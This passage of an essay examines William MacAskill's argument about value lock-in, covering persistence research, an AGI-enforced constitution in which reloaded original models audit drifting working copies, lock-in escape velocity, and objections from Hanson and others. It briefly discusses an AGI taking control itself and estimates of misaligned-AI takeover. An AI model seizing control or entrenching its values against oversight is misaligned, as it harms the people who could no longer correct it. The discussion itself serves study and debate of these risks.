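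Kelly's later tests add regional controls but still cover only one calculation per paper. It seems that some of these findings are real, but that their published significance is a poor guide to which ones. Voth himself accepts that researchers can try many pairs of variables and publish the ones that match. He notes that one might expect people in places that once hunted witches to hold harsher views of women today, but he knows of no paper that reports this, perhaps because researchers looked and found nothing.

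It is also unclear how an attitude would survive for centuries. Voth cites German data in which parents' answers account for only 7 to 11 percent of the variation in their children's trust and willingness to take risks, which implies a correlation of about 0.3. If attitudes passed only from parent to child at that rate, hardly any trace would remain after five generations, so neighbours, schools and churches probably account for much of the persistence.

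More recent research looks at the years in between. Jerven and Suesse (2025), in *On the persistence of persistence*, used tax revenues from 1900 to 2015 to estimate the capacity of African states. They found that the effects of population density and the identity of the colonising power did not persist. Their results for slave exports fitted the earlier literature better. Their subject is institutions rather than values, but attitudes can come and go too. Broadstreet's *Time-varying persistence* describes a study of Greek areas where the German army massacred civilians in the Second World War. Car sales there showed no special hostility to Germany until the Greek debt crisis, when sales of German cars fell more than elsewhere.

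### Stable climates and Confucian heritage

Giuliano and Nunn (2020), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, asked when traditions last. If conditions stay the same, customs that suited one generation will probably suit the next, so it makes sense to copy them. They measured how much the climate varied between 20-year generations from 500 to 1900. People whose ancestors lived with a more variable climate now care less about tradition and have kept less of their culture.

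Kelly's worry about neighbouring places may also apply here. If the finding holds, though, the rigidity of values depends partly on how stable their surroundings are, however old the values are. The finding would also give some support to MacAskill's claim that values are still plastic, because living conditions now change so much within a lifetime.

MacAskill cites the World Values Survey, which polls people in over a hundred countries, as evidence of Confucianism's influence. China, South Korea and other countries of "Confucian heritage" form a cluster on the survey's map of cultures. They score high on secular as opposed to traditional values, and about average on a scale that runs from concern with survival to self-expression. Protestant European countries score much higher on self-expression.

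MacAskill calls the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. He notes that the map uses only a handful of the survey's questions, which may not capture what people ordinarily mean by "traditional values", and that a country's average answer sometimes changes dramatically from one survey to the next. The countries in the cluster are also mostly neighbours, so they may resemble each other for reasons other than Confucius's influence.

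The same survey can support the opposite conclusion. Wiblin suggested to Brown that as countries grow richer and better educated, their people tend to become more secular and to value self-expression more, which might eventually have ended slavery. Brown gave this no weight, replying that the richest European countries of the eighteenth century were deeply committed to slavery, as was ancient Rome.

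### Lasting differences and hardening values

Persistence studies compare places, so they detect lasting differences between them, and these can remain even when the values themselves change completely. Suppose that 80 percent of people in one region and 70 percent in another approved of beating children in 1900, and that by 2000 the figures were 20 and 10 percent. A persistence study would find that the gap had lasted a century, even though majority opinion had reversed in both regions. Voth points out that attitudes to homosexuality, corporal punishment and women's work have changed drastically in about forty years, in the same societies where economists find traces of the distant past.

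A value can last for centuries without becoming harder to change. A custom that survives for 600 years may have been just as difficult to change in its first century as in its sixth. To find out whether values harden with age, researchers would have to compare how much similar pressures changed the same value when it was new and when it was old.

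## AGI as the point at which values could be fixed

Unlike his historical cases, MacAskill's forecast about AGI relies on a kind of mind no earlier ruler has had, one that people can copy exactly and that never has to die.

### Copying, growth and the end of rivals

Software can outlast the hardware it first ran on. In *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill gives the example of a version of the video game *Pong* that Atari released in 1977 and people can still play online. An AGI would also be software, so its owners could keep moving it to new computers. Alan Turing saw this in 1951, when he discussed the risk of machines taking control and remarked that "there would be no question of the machines dying".

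People could use such software to extend their own values far into the future. They could build an AGI that shares their goals and acts for them, specify its goals directly, or "upload" themselves by making digital copies of their minds. In his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading himself and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Stalin in fact died in 1953, and his successor denounced him within three years.

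MacAskill adds an argument about economic growth, because long life alone would not put anyone in charge of the world. In many economists' models, growth depends on how many people are looking for new ideas, and that number rises slowly. If AI systems could do this work, the number of workers could rise as fast as companies could build computers, and growth would accelerate. MacAskill's notes add that this might not happen if new ideas get harder to find, or if some essential tasks are hard to speed up however good AI is at the rest.

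When economies grow faster, the same head start produces a larger gap in output. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, one a year behind the other. If output doubles every nineteen years, as the world's recently has, the leader's economy is about 4 percent larger. If output doubles every year, the leader's economy is twice as large, and if it doubles every three months, sixteen times as large. MacAskill therefore expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all the others, even if no small group seizes power.

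A power that far ahead would face no serious competition from outside, and it could also prevent change from within. MacAskill thinks a dictator with AGI would more probably rule over subjects who sincerely approve of the regime than over the secretly hostile ones most people picture. The regime would have designed its subjects to approve, so it would hardly need to spy on them.

The same technology could stop moral change in a free society. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works similarly, it could end once people can choose the values of the next generation, most of whom MacAskill expects to be AIs. People may also learn to edit their own minds. A believer could then make his faith immune to evidence, and social pressure might lead many others to do the same with the respectable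 views of their time.

### The AGI-enforced constitution

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed account of how anyone could keep values from changing. MacAskill summarises it in *Persistent Path-Dependence* using the example of a dominant power that wants to keep a constitution in force forever, which would take four steps.

1. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
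2. It gives this AGI the means of enforcement. The AGI could run the country, or every police and military robot could obey the constitution, refer disputes to the AGI and stop anyone from building disloyal robots.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that encode what a neural network has learned, in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. It uses the original to check the AGIs that do the daily work. They have to keep learning, and their goals might shift as they do, so from time to time the regime reloads the original and asks whether they are still faithful.

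MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what the US Constitution means. But by 1791 Madison and Hamilton disagreed about whether the Constitution allowed a national bank. An original mind can preserve its authors' judgement, but they may never have agreed on a particular question.

A reloaded AGI would also have no information about events since its training, so somebody would have to brief it, and a slanted briefing could change its verdict. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several copies in different ways and having them debate. They also suggest majority votes. If each of nine copies had an independent 1 percent chance of judging wrongly, the majority would be wrong about once in 80 million cases. But copies of one mind tend to make the same mistakes, which a vote would not correct.

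A cautious regime could forbid any line of thought that might change its AGIs' values, or halt technological progress so that fewer new questions came up. Either measure would make the regime more stable, but with serious drawbacks. A society that stopped developing technology too early might never leave the Earth, and so would not outlast it. Finnveden and colleagues claim that AGI would make it feasible for such institutions to last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, but not that anyone is likely to build one.

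The method doesn't require a world ruler. One country could lock in its own constitution and keep its share of global power. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty if each could verify that the other's military AIs would obey it. If star systems are as hard to conquer as MacAskill told Patel, whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely. The rule for dividing them up, whether by auction or first come, first served, would then have permanent effects. MacAskill admits that defenders' advantages have always been temporary so far; castles, for example, protected their owners only until attackers had better weapons.

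### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could begin to entrench itself before it had all this technology. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the speed a rocket needs to escape a planet's gravity.

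How long leaders stay in power depends on how their risk of losing it changes. Suppose they have a 90 percent chance of surviving each period, the first period lasts ten years, and each later one is twice as long as the last. They would have about a 17 percent chance of surviving seventeen periods, which would cover 1.3 million years. If every period lasted ten years, the same span would take more than 130,000 periods, and their chance would be practically zero. If the periods doubled and the risk also halved each time, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, their chance of never losing power would be about 81 percent. MacAskill's argument depends on each period in power making the next one safer, which is plausible if the leaders control rapidly improving technology and much less so if they don't.

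MacAskill thinks it possible that the American founders will turn out to have steered the very long-term future. They wrote liberal values into the Constitution, and by his count those values have lasted for over 250 years in modified but recognisable form. The founders' influence would extend much further if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AGI-enforced institutions then embody those values. Amendment and reinterpretation would have kept the values alive until then, but they would become fixed only once AGIs enforced them.

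### MacAskill's estimates

In a 2022 note to his book, MacAskill estimated a more than 80 percent chance that value lock-in happens at some point, assuming that civilisation doesn't end first. He put the chance of lock-in this century above 10 percent. Both figures include outcomes in which more than one value system survives. He stressed that the numbers were extremely uncertain and that he would probably disagree with several of them by the time the book came out. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he estimated a roughly 10 percent chance of a narrower outcome, in which one power gains control this century, before people settle space.

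In 2025, MacAskill estimated that the variance in the future's value would fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so he is predicting how much of the uncertainty about the future will disappear.

A third of the variance is compatible with very different chances of lock-in, not just one in three. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds. If there is a one-in-three chance that this century settles the matter completely, the expected variance falls by a third. It also falls by a third if the century is certain to leave the outcome open but shift the odds to 79–21 in one direction or the other. The first case has a substantial chance of lock-in, but in the second the less likely outcome still has a 21 percent chance, so MacAskill's 2022 definition,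 under which one set of values very probably guides civilisation, would arguably not apply. We therefore can't tell from the 2025 figure whether he has raised or lowered his estimate of 10 percent.

He has changed his assumptions about AI, however. In 2022 he gave a 30 percent chance to faster-than-exponential economic growth this century, which AI might drive. In 2025 he cited forecasts on the website Metaculus of a 77 percent chance that AGI would arrive by 2045 and a 90 percent chance by 2100. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, calls lock-in this century "reasonably likely" and at least as likely as extinction. The comparison with extinction sets a low threshold by his earlier estimates, since in 2022 he put the risk of civilisation ending this century at no more than 1 percent, leaving aside AI takeover.

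### Hanson's objections

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson denies that immortality produces stable values. He writes that firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal, as do individual people's values during their lives. Software is immortal too, he adds, but its owners keep changing it, and old programs "rot", or stop working as the systems around them change.

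These examples count more against relying on long life alone than against the four-step constitution. A city has no exact copy of its founders to consult. The code of the 1977 *Pong* hasn't drifted at all, but what people want from a game has changed. Rot is a bigger problem, because an AGI that never learned anything new would become useless, while one that learned might change its values. The regime would have to keep choosing between the two. Step four is a way to manage that choice, but nobody has tried it with a system as capable as the constitution would need.

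Hanson also doubts that an AGI's values would form a separate module that learning would leave untouched. Recent research on actual AI systems gives him some support. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, compared ways of training older versions of the company's Claude models to behave well. A model trained directly on cases like those in a test improved on the test but not in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over much better, and cut its own misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas to about zero. But in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

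Developers can't yet reliably give an AGI the values they choose. That makes it harder to lock in chosen values deliberately, but values could still be locked in by accident. A regime could store and copy an AGI with badly understood values just as easily as one with the right values, and the AGI might take control itself. MacAskill put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 3 percent this century. In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, a forecaster puts it at 35 percent and criticises him for discussing aligned AI first when nobody knows how to align an AGI.

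Hanson's other main objection is that immortality doesn't lead to a takeover. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely. He thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios could produce a permanent world ruler, and he considers it unlikely. In that scenario, known as "foom", a single AI suddenly leaps in ability and quickly outgrows everyone else.

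The mechanisms in *Persistent Path-Dependence* depend less on foom. A country could get far ahead over several years of rapid growth, and treaties or well-defended star systems could fix the balance between several powers without a takeover. But rivals might catch up by copying the leader's technology, and no defensive advantage has ever been permanent. Hanson adds that even a ruler of the whole Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That is a fair objection to "forever", but MacAskill's definition of lock-in requires only an extremely long time.

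### What to do before lock-in

MacAskill wants to use the time remaining before lock-in for what he calls moral exploration. Since present values are probably wrong in ways nobody has noticed, he would rather improve how people arrive at their values than pick the final ones. A reviewer in Prospect agrees and calls this a commitment to "meta-values". If a society encourages reason, reflection and empathy, lock-in might do less damage whenever it comes.

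As part of his programme, MacAskill favours greater cultural and political diversity, with places free to experiment with different rules. In his notes he discusses Shenzhen, one of China's special economic zones, where income per person rose from $122 in 1980 to $29,498 in 2019. He also acknowledges that such zones have not, on average, grown faster than the countries around them. Experiments can still be worthwhile if others copy the successes and abandon the failures. But MacAskill insists that growth is a poor test of values, because getting rich or having many children doesn't make a society morally better. He therefore wants ideas to spread by persuasion, which requires certain forms of free speech.

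MacAskill's ideal is the long reflection, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what a flourishing society would be before doing anything irreversible. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this. Patel objected that if today's values are better than average by luck, a thousand years of further change might make them worse. MacAskill replied that moral change isn't random, because good arguments have some influence, though he conceded that their influence is weak. Hanson also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far.

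In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of a broader goal he calls "viatopia", a society on course for a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. It would keep many options open, avoid war and help better arguments win. He compares it to lost travellers who climb to higher ground before deciding where to go.

There may be too little time for any of this. MacAskill told Patel that anyone who expects history to end within ten years shouldn't try to promote better values broadly, because such work takes a long time to have an effect. He said modern movements can grow quickly, and gave a rough figure of 30 percent a year for effective altruism. At that rate a movement grows tenfold in under nine years. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists ways to gain time, such as international limits on computing power for AI, a temporary ban on claiming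 resources in space, and treaties that lapse unless governments renew them.

### Who guards the open future?

Several of these proposals require enforcement. This leads to what MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox, in which society must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He argues that without any limits, the ideologies that gain the most military power and suppress their competitors would eventually win. He suggests international norms or laws to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market. His colleague Toby Ord would lock in a commitment to avoid extinction and other terrible outcomes, and little else for now.

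Hanson thinks this remedy could cause the lock-in it is meant to prevent. A central power strong enough to keep the world from changing during a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, would also be strong enough to impose its own values. He accepts that competition might eventually make values converge, but expects convergence to happen much faster under a central regulator. He complains that MacAskill doesn't consider this danger.

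Hanson's complaint is too strong, since MacAskill discussed the danger with Patel that same year. MacAskill wanted strong treaties on a few shared problems, such as climate change and new weapons of mass destruction, without a world government that would impose one vision of society. Patel answered that central authorities in federations tend to gain power even when constitutions restrict them, citing the United States and the European Union. MacAskill agreed that this could be a worry, depending on the central authority's culture. That doesn't fully answer Hanson, because a central authority that starts with a liberal culture might lose it.

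MacAskill and Assadi have since given a numerical example of the trade-off. In it, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 percent to zero, but would permanently lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5 percent worse. If a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. The example fits Hanson's warning well, but the result depends on the invented numbers. If the extinction risk were 10 percent, the government would be the better choice.

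Dividing power is one way to reduce the danger. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill argued that a coalition of democracies would be safer than any single actor as the builder of superintelligence. Treaties that expire also help, since a regulator has to keep winning consent. But a regulator that controlled the world's armies could probably secure its own renewal, and an expiry date would also let good protections lapse.

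Schliesser objects that nobody authorised MacAskill's movement to legislate for humanity, and this objection would remain even if the safeguards worked. In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, he quotes MacAskill's hope of removing the risk of lock-in altogether, which would reassure rival powers that they don't need to race to get there first. Schliesser draws attention to the "we" in that passage. He also distinguishes a plurality of values from deeply entrenched moral disagreement. Anyone who accepts such disagreement has to tolerate people with closed minds, who don't want moral exploration and may find some of its results repugnant. Schliesser expects them to resist if they feel that nobody has considered their consciences.

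Joshua Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, points out that openness is a controversial value that later generations may regret, but he still considers it the most prudent way to respect their autonomy. MacAskill could add that doing nothing also shapes the future, since it leaves the choice to whoever gains power first. That is a good reason to argue for openness, which people can do without anyone's permission. Banning space settlement or limiting a country's population is different, because it binds people who never agreed to it.
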